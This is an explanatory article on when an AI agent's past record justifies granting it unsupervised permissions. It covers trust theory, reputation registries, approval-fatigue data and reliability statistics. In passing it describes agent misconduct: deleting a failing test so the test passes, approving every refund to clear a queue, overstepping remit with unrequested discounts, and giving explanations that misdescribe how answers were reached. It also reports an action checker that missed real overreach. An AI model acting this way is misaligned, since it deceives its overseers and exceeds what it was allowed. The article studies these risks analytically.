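# Whether an AI agent's track record should earn it trust on unfamiliar tasks

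## What it means to trust an agent on its record

An AI agent is a language model with tools, instructions and memory that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files, running programs, sending messages or moving money. Whoever deploys one has to decide which actions it may take without a person's approval, and they often decide by looking at how the agent has done so far. Suppose a small software company's coding agent has completed 300 tasks, mostly bug fixes, without a serious error, and an engineer read each change before it went live. The company also has a backlog of refund requests, and its owner must decide whether the agent may now handle them without anyone reviewing the results. How strongly the 300 results support saying yes depends on what fixing bugs has in common with paying refunds, and on what happens when a refund goes wrong.

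The owner is deciding whether to grant a permission, which lets the agent do something without a person's prior approval. The evidence is the agent's track record, which consists of the recorded outcomes of its past tasks and whatever is known about how people or tests checked each one. Errors that nobody looks for don't get recorded, so 300 unchecked tasks would make a much weaker record than 300 checked ones. An agent's reputation is its track record as others can see it, usually summarized as ratings or a score. The owner has the record itself, but a stranger hiring the same agent through a marketplace would have only its reputation, perhaps as a trust score. A trust score is a number computed from the record and used to determine what the agent may do, as in several existing and proposed permission schemes. Its scope is the kinds of task and the level of stakes to which it applies.

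For the purpose of granting permissions, trust is one party's reliance on an agent to do a particular kind of task at a particular level of stakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to agents, similarly separates trust from reputation. It treats reputation as public and verifiable, and trust as private, with a threshold that each delegator sets for the task. An agent with a high overall reputation can therefore still fall below the threshold for a particular high-stakes task.

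*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes an agent as an assemblage of parts that can be changed separately: the underlying model, its instructions, the rules on which tools it may use, and its stored memory. A change to any of them may change what the agent does. If the company gives its coding agent a refund policy to follow and access to the payment system, it has changed the agent's instructions and tool rules before the first customer writes in.

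### Who trusts whom to do what

Most philosophers who write about trust think that saying you trust someone is shorthand for something with three parts. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), analysed trust as a relation in which one person trusts another with some valued thing. The political theorist Russell Hardin's more general version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, is "A trusts B to do X". Katherine Hawley likewise took the basic relation to involve two people and a task. In an everyday example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, you might trust your neighbour to water your plants while you are away, but not to look after your daughter. In the company's case, A is the owner, B is the coding agent and X is fixing bugs under review. Trusting the agent to pay refunds without review is a different relation,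 which needs its own grounds.

Some philosophers disagree that trust always means trusting someone to do something. Paul Faulkner points to infants, who trust their mothers without any thought of a task, and concludes that two-part trust, in which one person simply trusts another, must come first. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust with love and friendship, which hardly anyone would analyse in terms of a particular task. These are fair points about families and friends, but they have little bearing on permissions. A permission is always permission to do something, so an owner who "just trusts" an agent still has to specify which actions it may take.

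Baier also noticed that trusting someone usually means leaving them some discretion over how to look after the thing in their care. Refunds often require discretion, such as when a customer writes in two days after the deadline with a plausible story about a hospital stay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more A watches and constrains B, the less A is trusting B. While the engineer read every change, the owner was relying on the agent and the engineer together. Without review, the owner would be relying on the agent alone for the first time.

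Many of the same philosophers hold that trust is more than reliance. For Baier, trust also involves depending on the other's good will, which is why people who trusted can feel betrayed rather than just disappointed, as they would be if they had merely relied. Hawley replaces good will with a commitment. Whether software can have either is an open question, though Karen Jones wrote as early as 1996 that agents "natural or artificial" can be trusted, while machinery can only be relied on. The owner doesn't have to settle that question, because a decision about refunds needs only what Faulkner calls predictive trust, which is reliance together with a belief that the other party will do what they are relied on to do.

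Engineers who study automation also ask when such a belief fits the facts. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, calls the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do calibration. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust. The review's examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Trust that falls short of capability is distrust, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and put the controllers' benefits at risk.

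Lee and See add a second measure to calibration, which they call specificity. Trust with high functional specificity reflects what each function or mode of a system can do, while trust with low functional specificity reflects the system as a whole. Trust can be calibrated without being specific. Suppose an agent gets 99 percent of bug fixes right but only 80 percent of database migrations (changes to how a program stores its data), and nine in ten of its tasks are bug fixes. Its overall success rate is about 97 percent. An owner who expects 97 percent is perfectly calibrated on the agent as a whole but overtrusts it by 17 percentage points on migrations. Lee and See also describe temporal specificity, which the crew of the *Royal Majesty* needed, in which trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment or from one situation to another.

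### Competence and conduct

An agent can fail in competence, which is whether it can do a task, or in conduct, which is whether it does what it was asked, within the limits set, when it could do otherwise. An agent that handles refunds fails in competence if it misreads a purchase date and pays a customer who missed the deadline. It fails in conduct if it grants every request because that is the quickest way to clear the queue, even though it can identify the ones that the policy excludes.

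The distinction is an old one in writing about people. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, a series of online profiles, contrasts the scheming manipulator with two much nicer people who are also untrustworthy: one who cannot say no, takes on too much and misses deadlines, and one who overestimates their own skills. She suspects that many of us let others down in these ways far more often than through deliberate dishonesty. The overconfident person lacks a particular kind of competence, the ability to tell where their skill ends. In *Trust, Distrust, and Epistemic Injustice* (2016), Hawley writes that when we call someone trustworthy, we assume that they can judge their own competence and that they offer information only where they have it. A refund agent would need the same ability to recognise that a case is odd. Whether it then passes the case to a person, as its instructions require,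 even when guessing would be quicker, is a matter of conduct.

An agent can behave badly without bad intentions. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. The babysitter may mean well, but has acted in an untrustworthy way by taking charge of more than the parents handed over. An AI agent that notices a run of complaints about one product and emails every buyer a discount code has done much the same. Conduct in this sense is what the agent does with the discretion it has, and an owner can assess it without a theory of what goes on inside a language model.

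Lee and See divide the grounds for trusting a machine into performance (what it does and has done), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). They match these with ability, integrity and benevolence, the grounds for trusting a person in an influential account by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. A track record consists of performance, so any conclusion people draw from it about process or purpose is a further inference, though often a reasonable one. Lee and See add that trust resting on only one of these grounds can be quite volatile.

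### Four degrees of unfamiliarity

In statistics and machine learning, any difference between the tasks on which an agent built its record and its new tasks is called a distribution shift. Some shifts are so slight that nobody would worry about them.

The mildest kind of unfamiliarity is a new input to the same task. For example, an agent that fixes bugs may get a report about a file it has never opened, but the program is the same, and the same tests and the same engineer will check the fix. Every use of a record involves at least this much novelty, because the record is used to predict how the agent will do on work it hasn't done yet.

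The mix of known tasks can also change. The agent that succeeds on 99 percent of bug fixes and 80 percent of migrations will drop from 97 to about 90 percent overall if migrations become half its work, even though it has become no worse at either. The owner can predict this drop from a record that lists results by type of task, but not from a single overall score.

When an agent takes on a new kind of task, its record contains no examples of that work. Refunds differ from bug fixes in the knowledge and tools they require and in what counts as a good result. Tomašev and colleagues list features on which delegated tasks vary, and several of them differ between these two tasks. One is verifiability, or how easy it is to check the outcome. A test suite can show within minutes that a bug fix works, but a customer wrongly refused a refund may go elsewhere without reporting the mistake. Another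 is subjectivity, or how much success depends on preference, which is low when fixing a crash and higher when deciding whether a customer's hardship justifies a refund.

The stakes or the agent's opportunities can change while the task stays the same. An agent that has paid refunds of up to $50 and may now pay up to $5,000 reads the same kind of message and applies the same policy, but a mistake can cost more and a customer has more to gain by deceiving it. An agent whose work an engineer no longer reviews can take a shortcut that the engineer would have caught.

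A task is unfamiliar in the strict sense only if the agent's record includes no tasks of that kind, or none with the same stakes or opportunities. The refund proposal is a new kind of task and also brings new stakes or opportunities.

### The argument for extending trust

Few owners spell out their reasoning when they promote an agent that has done well. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

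1. The record shows a high success rate on the tasks it covers.
2. The success came from the agent's own stable ability, and not from luck, selection or surroundings.
3. The new task draws on that ability.
4. The agent's conduct stays the same when stakes and opportunities change.
5. The agent that would do the new task is the one that earned the record.

Therefore the owner can expect similar success on the new task, and may grant the permission.

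How much the argument depends on each premise varies with how unfamiliar the task is. For one more bug fix under the same review, the third and fourth premises are close to trivial, and the argument rests on the other three. The third is more open to doubt when the task is of a new kind, the fourth when the stakes are higher or there is less oversight, and the fifth when the underlying model has been updated, even if the work has not changed. Small doubts also add up. An owner who is 90 percent sure of each premise, and whose doubts are independent, should be only 59 percent sure that all five hold. If one of them is false, the agent might still do well, but the 300 bug fixes would no longer be much reason to expect it.

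The argument uses the record only to predict behavior. Hu and colleagues stress that, with people, reputation also rewards and punishes, so a seller who fears bad ratings behaves better. They argue that this effect depends on the rated party experiencing a damaged reputation as a loss, which they do not think can be assumed of a language model agent. The five premises do not include the claim that the agent cares about its record. The fourth premise does need some reason to expect steady conduct, but for an agent that reason may have to be something other than fear of a bad rating.

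The conclusion also contains two claims, that the agent will probably succeed and that it should therefore be given permission, and the premises support only the first. Granting permission also means accepting whatever happens when the agent fails. If an agent handles 99 refunds in 100 correctly, the one error may cost the company $30 and require an apology. The same error rate would be alarming in an agent that permanently deletes customer accounts. Tomašev and colleagues count criticality (how bad a failure would be) and reversibility (how far anyone can undo it), along with the chance of success, among the features that should govern delegation. A modest record can be enough for drafting emails that a person will read before sending.

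People also sometimes let others do things without being confident that they will do them well. Philosophers speak of therapeutic trust when parents leave a teenager in charge of the house, half expecting trouble, in the hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. An owner might let an agent handle a few small refunds just to find out how it does. The owner can also change how much a failure would cost. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance, which lowers the cost of a crash without making one less likely. Similarly, a $50 limit on unreviewed refunds lowers the cost of the agent's mistakes to the company, and the owner can set it without learning anything new about the agent.

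## How reputation and permission schemes for AI agents work

The owner in the refund example can look through the coding agent's 300 tasks and decide for themselves. That is less practical for a company that runs hundreds of agents, and hardly possible for an agent that has to choose within seconds between other agents it has never dealt with. Several schemes therefore use rules to turn past results into permissions. The delegation framework by Tomašev and colleagues covers the whole process, but it is only a proposal. The ERC-8004 registries, which are public databases of agents' identities and ratings, have been running since January 2026. Many people who let an agent work unsupervised use neither, and stop checking its work once they are used to the agent.

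### From a finished task to a permission

Any such scheme has to follow roughly the same steps. Someone records how a task turned out and attributes the result to an agent. The scheme combines that result with earlier ones and compares the total with a threshold. The agent's authority then grows, shrinks or stays the same.

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish monitoring outcomes from monitoring the process. An outcome record might be a mark for success or failure, a score from 1 to 10 or a written comment. A process record also covers the intermediate steps, the resources the agent used and its methods. It takes more effort to keep, but some problems are hard to notice without it. If the coding agent makes a failing test pass, the outcome looks the same whether it fixed the bug or deleted the test.

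Someone also has to check the outcome before it counts toward the agent's record. The client (whoever set the task) can do this directly, which suits code that comes with tests, or can bring in a trusted auditor. If the task is to run a particular program, a cryptographic proof can show that the agent ran it correctly without revealing the data. The framework also allows several agents to judge the result, with rewards for those who agree with the majority. In the proposed scheme, a task counts as successful unless the client disputes it within a fixed period. Mistakes can still surface months later, and the agent's score is then lowered retroactively, but until that happens the record overstates the quality of the work.

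Responsibility for a result is harder to assign when agents subcontract. Suppose agent A gives part of a job to B, which gives part of that to C. A often can't watch C, so B sends a signed report on C's work, and A has to judge how well B checks that work. If C gets it wrong, A holds B liable, and B has to seek recourse from C. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it makes B's record partly a record of C's work, and B may do worse with a different subcontractor. An agent may also lose reputation for faithfully carrying out a client's malicious instruction, so Tomašev and colleagues want audits to distinguish poor execution by the agent from malicious instructions by the client.

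Once the client accepts the work, it issues a signed certificate that agent B completed a given task, on a given date, to a given specification. The certificate contains much of what a later reader would need to judge whether the task resembled their own. Condensing hundreds of certificates into a reputation can remove much of that detail.

The simplest kind of reputation in the framework is a ledger that nobody can alter afterwards. For each task, it records the result, the resources consumed, whether the agent kept to its deadline and constraints, and how the client rated the output. Such a ledger can still mislead, because, as Tomašev and colleagues warn, an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. An agent that had corrected 500 typos, for example, might have a perfect ledger in which every entry was true. An owner who gives a new agent only easy jobs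 will produce the same record, even if the agent didn't plan it.

One proposal is a web of trust, in which an agent's reputation is a collection of signed credentials, each for a particular skill or setting. A client could search for agents with a credential in translating legal documents, issued by an organisation that the client respects. One such web is a registry proposed for Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single operator can rewrite it). There, a gatekeeper admits an agent if a chain of endorsements connects them and every endorsement meets a minimum level of trust. Several weak endorsements don't add up to a strong one, and the gatekeeper can block a chain by refusing to rely on any one of the agents in it. How useful a credential is depends on what the issuer did before signing it, so an endorsement from a client who liked one translation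 isn't much better than a rating.

Reputation can also rest on how an agent works. An agent might receive a transparency score for the clarity and soundness of its explanations, and a safety score for following set protocols. These scores come closer to a record of conduct than a list of results does. But as Tomašev and colleagues point out when they discuss monitoring, the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always match its internal process. An agent could therefore earn a good transparency score with plausible explanations that misdescribe how it reached its answers.

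When each client applies its own threshold, agents get what Tomašev and colleagues call graduated authority. Agents with little trust face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. For routine work that is easy to undo, an agent can hold a standing permission as long as its score stays above the threshold. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, an agent gets access only when a task needs it and only until that task ends, however high its score, and in some cases a person must approve the access first. At the software company, looking up an order could be a standing permission, while a $5,000 refund would need a new permission each time.

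One reason for the caution is that an attacker can trick an agent into misusing valid credentials, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. A good record offers little protection, because the attacker wants the access that the agent earned with it. The framework also limits the damage by having agents pass on less access than they hold. An agent that subcontracts part of a refund job might let the subcontractor read only one customer's orders.

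Permissions can also end automatically. A sudden drop in an agent's score, or an alarm from software that watches for suspicious behavior, would immediately cancel its access all the way down the chain of subcontractors. The alarm would probably have to trigger most cancellations, because an average over a long record is stable, which is useful for comparing agents but makes the score slow to reflect a sudden failure. If the coding agent had 300 successes and then destroyed a customer database, its success rate would fall from 100 to 99.7 percent. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest damping changes in reputation so that one failure doesn't set off a cascade of reassigned tasks, and this would make the score react even more slowly.

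### Ratings in a public registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, so that agents from different organisations can deal with each other without prior contact. In an early draft on Ethereum's standards site, security was meant to be proportional to the value at risk, in tasks ranging from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the deployed version on three blockchains up to May 2026 and counted more than 170,000 registered agents and over 150,000 ratings.

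One of the standard's three registries, the Identity Registry, gives each agent a numbered token that the agent's owner holds and can sell. The token links to a registration file with the agent's name, description and service addresses, and the owner can change the link. Ratings are attached to the token's number, so they remain when the token has a new owner or when the owner replaces the agent's program.

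The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for instance by someone who reruns the job with money at stake. The designers meant these checks for high-stakes tasks, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of the registry on the blockchains they studied. That left only the client ratings in the Reputation Registry, both for low-stakes tasks such as ordering pizza and for high-stakes ones such as medical work.

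A rating in the deployed Reputation Registry has these main fields:

| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The number of the agent's identity token | 22 |
| Client | The blockchain address that sent the rating | The customer's address |
| Value | A whole number, positive or negative | 98 |
| Decimals | How many digits of the value come after the decimal point | 0 |
| Two tags (optional) | Free text about what the value measures | "translation", "legal" |
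| Link to a file (optional) | Details such as the task and a proof of payment | A report on the translation |

The value can represent almost anything. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, a page for developers, lists an uptime of 99.77 percent, which a client would enter as 9977 with two decimals. It also lists a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenues of $560, which both appear as 560 with no decimals and differ only in their tags. A program that averaged the uptime and the response time would get a meaningless figure of about 330.

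Anyone with an address on the blockchain can rate an agent, except its owner and authorised operators. Raters don't have to show that they ever hired the agent. They can revoke a rating, which marks it as withdrawn without deleting it. Revocations may be rare, since *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains none.

The contracts (the programs that run the registries) calculate an agent's score on request and do not store an official one. To get a score, a reader calls a function with a list of clients whose ratings should count and, optionally, one or both tags. The function returns the plain average of the matching ratings that have not been revoked, so an agent's score can vary with the clients and tags chosen. According to Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, the documentation for a copy of the contracts, the function also returns the number of ratings, so a reader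 can tell an average of two ratings from an average of 200.

Suppose an agent has ratings for 190 translations, all 98, and for 10 contract reviews, all 40. Its overall average is

(190 × 98 + 10 × 40) / 200 = 95.1

*AgentValve* (2026), a paper on authorising payments in markets for AI agents, uses 90 as a representative threshold for trust, and this agent's unfiltered average is well above that. A client who needs a contract reviewed and filters by that tag gets an average of 40. The agent's legal work barely affects the unfiltered average, which would still be 93.1 if all ten contract reviews had scored 0. A client who filters for refunds correctly gets no ratings, because the record contains no refunds.

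The filter works in this example because the clients put the kind of task in the tag, but in practice many don't. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry*, documentation from a company that runs a website for browsing the registries, lists quality, safety, cost, speed and accuracy as common tags. These distinguish a fast agent from an accurate one, but a quality score can still combine ratings for translations and contract reviews. The linked file can name the task, but the file is optional. Tags also have no standard meaning or scale. Xiong and colleagues found 19 ratings on Ethereum tagged "review", with a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, so some clients had evidently rated out of 5 and others out of 100.

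The designers left such problems to whoever builds on the registries. Quicknode's site, for instance, counts only values from 0 to 100 with tags from an approved list, gives less weight to addresses with little history, and factors in how many different clients an agent has had. It publishes an average for each tag and an overall score that combines them, but a hurried reader may look only at the overall score. Xiong and colleagues also found many false ratings, which more careful arithmetic can't make up for.

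*AgentValve* points out that when a buyer program turns a reputation score directly into a payment, nothing in the reputation system limits how much money is at risk. An agent with good ratings for $10 translations could be given a $10,000 job. The caps in Tomašev and colleagues' graduated authority would prevent this, but someone has to set them, and the ratings don't show how high they should be. The standard rating fields don't include the value of the job.

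### Approval by habit

A developer who gradually stops checking an agent does so without a formula. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked this change among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, the agent asked before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

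More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The numbers fit that conclusion, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may also be setting harder tasks, which would need more correction.

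It is hard to tell how much of the change was a response to the agent's record. Because asking was the default, some users may have disliked the setting from the start and only changed it later. People whose agent kept making mistakes may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, in which case the later figures would come mostly from satisfied users.

The permissions users grant this way can cover much more than they have seen the agent do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered anything run through Python or a similar programming language, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing every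 command. A developer who writes such a rule after watching the agent run fifty harmless Python scripts has also approved a script that empties a folder, even though the agent's record doesn't cover that task.

### What too little trust costs

Reviewing everything an agent does takes a lot of time and can achieve little. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's figures from August 2026. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a rate of 93 percent and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, since most prompts are probably for harmless commands that should be approved. Stronger evidence is that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents to them, so they do push back when the question seems worth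 their time.

Anthropic also tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, so an owner guarding a real customer database would probably do better. The lack of stakes is a less convincing explanation for the decline over the session. Tomašev and colleagues worry about the same effect, and would let tasks with low stakes or little uncertainty run without interruption so that people have attention left for the others.

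Suppose the agent gets one refund in 100 wrong, a review takes five minutes, and the reviewer catches one error in seven, about the same rate as Anthropic's testers. The company then pays for about 700 reviews, or 58 hours of work, to catch one error. If a wrong refund costs $30, the company would be better off without the reviews. Spending 58 hours to catch one mistaken account deletion might be worthwhile, though finding a more attentive reviewer would be better.

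Asking for permission also delays work. Anthropic reports that among business customers, users of Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't stop to ask about each action, submit about 25 percent more code changes for review. They chose the mode, so some of them may already have been more productive.

Anthropic argues that people generally give models less latitude than the models can handle, and calls this gap a deployment overhang. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 percent of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that existing models could already have worked for longer than people let them. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

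The company also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 percent success rate. This is weaker evidence for the argument, because few owners would stop reviewing an agent that fails half the time. Anthropic also notes that the five hours is human working time, which isn't directly comparable with the agent's own running time. Nearly all the other evidence comes from programming, where results are easy to check, and Anthropic accepts that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine or finance.

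Even where an agent could handle more autonomy than it has, nobody is obliged to grant it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability. A company may have a very capable refund agent and still want a person to decide hardship cases. Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, and wants regulators to ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene.

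Anthropic's remedy for approval fatigue hardly depends on the agent's track record. In auto mode, a separate AI model checks actions that could do damage and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. In the experiment with the paid testers, this model blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Some of that difference may arise because people use the two modes for different work.

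Anthropic is assessing its own product here, but it also publishes less flattering results and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An earlier version of the checker missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, sometimes because the user had approved something similar before.

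## What a run of successes proves, and for which tasks

The argument for extending trust assumes that the agent has a high success rate on the tasks its record covers. The coding agent has gone 300 tasks without a serious error, but it could still make one, so the owner needs to know which failure rates are plausible given that record.

### What failure rate a clean run rules out

Suppose the agent has the same probability x of a serious error on every task, and errors are independent, meaning that an error on one task doesn't change the chance of an error on the next. The agent then completes one task cleanly with probability 1 − x, and n tasks in a row with probability (1 − x)^n. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) takes this expression as the standard starting point for assessing software. The chance of 300 clean tasks would be about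 one in five million if x were 5 percent, and 74 percent if x were 0.1 percent. The 300 tasks therefore rule out the first rate but are hardly any evidence against the second.

The usual dividing line is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − x)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − x) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small x, ln(1 − x) is close to −x, so

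x ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the upper bound on an agent's failure rate at about 1 percent after 300 tasks without a serious error. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the agent would need about 30,000 such tasks, or more than eight years of work at ten tasks a day. A single serious error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

The 95 percent confidence in this bound means that if the true failure rate were above it, a run this long without a failure would happen at most 5 percent of the time (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2019, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*). The owner can't conclude from this alone that the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 1 percent, because that would also require some belief about the rate before seeing any results.

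The Beta update is a simple way to revise such a belief. The owner starts with two numbers, which work like counts of imaginary past successes and failures, then adds each real success to the first and each real failure to the second. The estimated chance of success on the next task is the first number divided by the sum of the two. An owner with no idea how good the agent is can start with one of each, which treats every success rate as equally likely. After n successes in n tasks, the estimate is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 99.7 percent for the coding agent. An owner with good reason to start with 99 successes and one failure would get nearly the same estimate. After only three successes in three tasks, though, the first owner's estimate would be 80 percent and the second's would be 99 percent.

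An agent can have a high chance of succeeding on its next task but a poor chance of another long clean run. The owner who started with one success and one failure should give only even odds that the next 300 tasks will all be free of serious errors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive the equivalent result for running time. If a program has run for some period without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has a 50:50 chance of running for the same period again without failing.

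A permission scheme often needs one cautious number that allows for short records. One option is the Wilson lower bound, which is roughly the lowest true success rate at which the agent's results would not be surprising. For n successes in n tasks, it is n/(n + 3.84), which gives 72 percent after ten tasks and 98.7 percent after 300. (The usual version of the bound is slightly stricter than the rule of three because it allows a 2.5 percent chance of error on the low side.) An agent with 297 successes in 300 tasks has a bound of 97.1 percent, so it ranks above an agent with ten out of ten. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) uses the bound for high-stakes decisions about which agent's information to keep. It calculates the bound separately for each domain, so an agent trusted in coding starts from a neutral score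 on its first medical task.

### When 300 tasks are worth fewer

These calculations assume the 300 results are independent. Suppose instead that the tasks came in 30 batches of ten near-identical repairs, and that the agent always got each batch either all right or all wrong. The record would then contain only 30 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10 percent.

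Salako and Zhao give several reasons why software failures cluster. Difficult inputs often arrive together, as when a self-driving car meets a sudden change in road conditions. A first failure can also corrupt a program's internal state and make the next failure more likely. An agent could have a similar problem if it saves a wrong conclusion in its memory and keeps relying on it. They also find situations in which a spotless run justifies less confidence than a run with some failures, possibly because closely linked tasks also produce long clean runs, whereas scattered failures suggest that the tasks are not linked.

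The record counts any serious error that the engineer missed as a success. If reviewers catch a fraction d of serious errors, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes roughly 3/(d × n), where n is the number of tasks. If a reviewer catches half of these errors, the 300 tasks show only that the failure rate is below 2 percent. If a reviewer catches one in seven, about the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands, the bound is 7 percent.

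A longer record makes up for errors that a reviewer misses at random, but not for errors that the grader never counts. If the company's tests don't check for security holes, the agent can pass them 30,000 times and its rate of security errors will still be unknown. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and noted that faster computers had made very extensive testing practical. Doubts had then shifted from the number of tests to the test oracle, which is whatever decides if a result is correct.

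The agent may also influence which tasks it does. If it can hand difficult tickets back to a person, its record covers only the tickets it kept. That record is still a fair guide to the tickets it will keep in future, as long as it can go on handing back the others. If the owner removes that option, perhaps because the agent has done so well, the agent will have to handle difficult tickets on which it has no record.

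### When the mix of tasks changes

An overall failure rate is an average of the rates for different kinds of task, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose an agent fails on 0.5 percent of routine tasks and 10 percent of hard ones. If 90 percent of its work is routine, its overall failure rate is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%

If the owner moves it to a job where only 40 percent of the work is routine, the rate becomes

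0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.2%

The agent fails more than four times as often. An owner with separate results for each kind of task can predict this by weighting each result by how common that kind of task is in the new job, as in the earlier example of bug fixes and migrations.

Reweighting often gives the most weight to the results that the owner knows least precisely. If the 10 percent comes from three failures in 30 hard tasks, the true failure rate for hard tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to 26 percent. The forecast for the new job then ranges from about 2 to 16 percent. Repeating the same 30 tasks would only partly help. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that more attempts at a fixed set of tasks can settle how reliable an agent is on that set, but leave uncertainty about the tasks outside it. Even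 this result assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work in question because, as they write, "more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix."

Suppose also that 5 percent of the new work is of a kind the agent has never done, and that the rest has the 40/60 mix. If u is the failure rate on the unseen kind, the overall rate is

0.95 × 6.2% + 0.05 × u

The record puts no limit on u, so u could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and the total could be anything from 5.9 to 10.9 percent. Another 30,000 tasks of the old kinds wouldn't limit u either. To narrow it down, the owner would need other evidence, such as tests of how far AI models' competence carries over from one task to another.

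The rule of three does give an upper bound on how common an unseen kind of task is likely to be, as long as work keeps coming from the same source. If none of 300 tickets involved a database migration, migrations probably make up less than 1 percent of all tickets. The bound no longer applies once the owner moves the agent to the refund queue, where every task is of a kind it has never seen.

### What safety engineers concluded

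Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants have argued for decades about what a clean record proves, because some of their software must almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. With only test results to go on, engineers would need a billion failure-free hours, or more than 100,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more. A strong prior belief that the software is reliable could make up for the missing test hours, but it would have to be nearly as strong as the conclusion. Someone who concludes from a thousand hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million without failing must essentially have believed that already.

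If a bridge holds 40 tonnes, an engineer can be confident that it will hold 39. We can't make the same inference about software, because it fails under particular combinations of events, not when some measurable stress gets too high. Many of these combinations are very rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

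One response was to limit the reliability anyone could claim for software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time did not allow designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so any greater safety had to come from separate protective systems. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini objected that readers had taken figures like this as a universal limit, when the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. The software company's problem is milder. A few hundred correct refunds would show that $30 errors are tolerably rare, but not that the agent will delete the wrong customer's account less than once in 10,000 tasks.

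Suppliers who want to use existing software in a new product often argue that it is "proven in use", citing years of trouble-free service as evidence that it is safe. The international safety standards IEC 61508, for electronic systems, and ISO 26262, for road vehicles, recognise such arguments. The hard part is showing that the new setting resembles the old one. Bishop (2013), in an email to other safety engineers titled *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, called this "pretty tricky" and doubted whether anything could be claimed if the settings differed.

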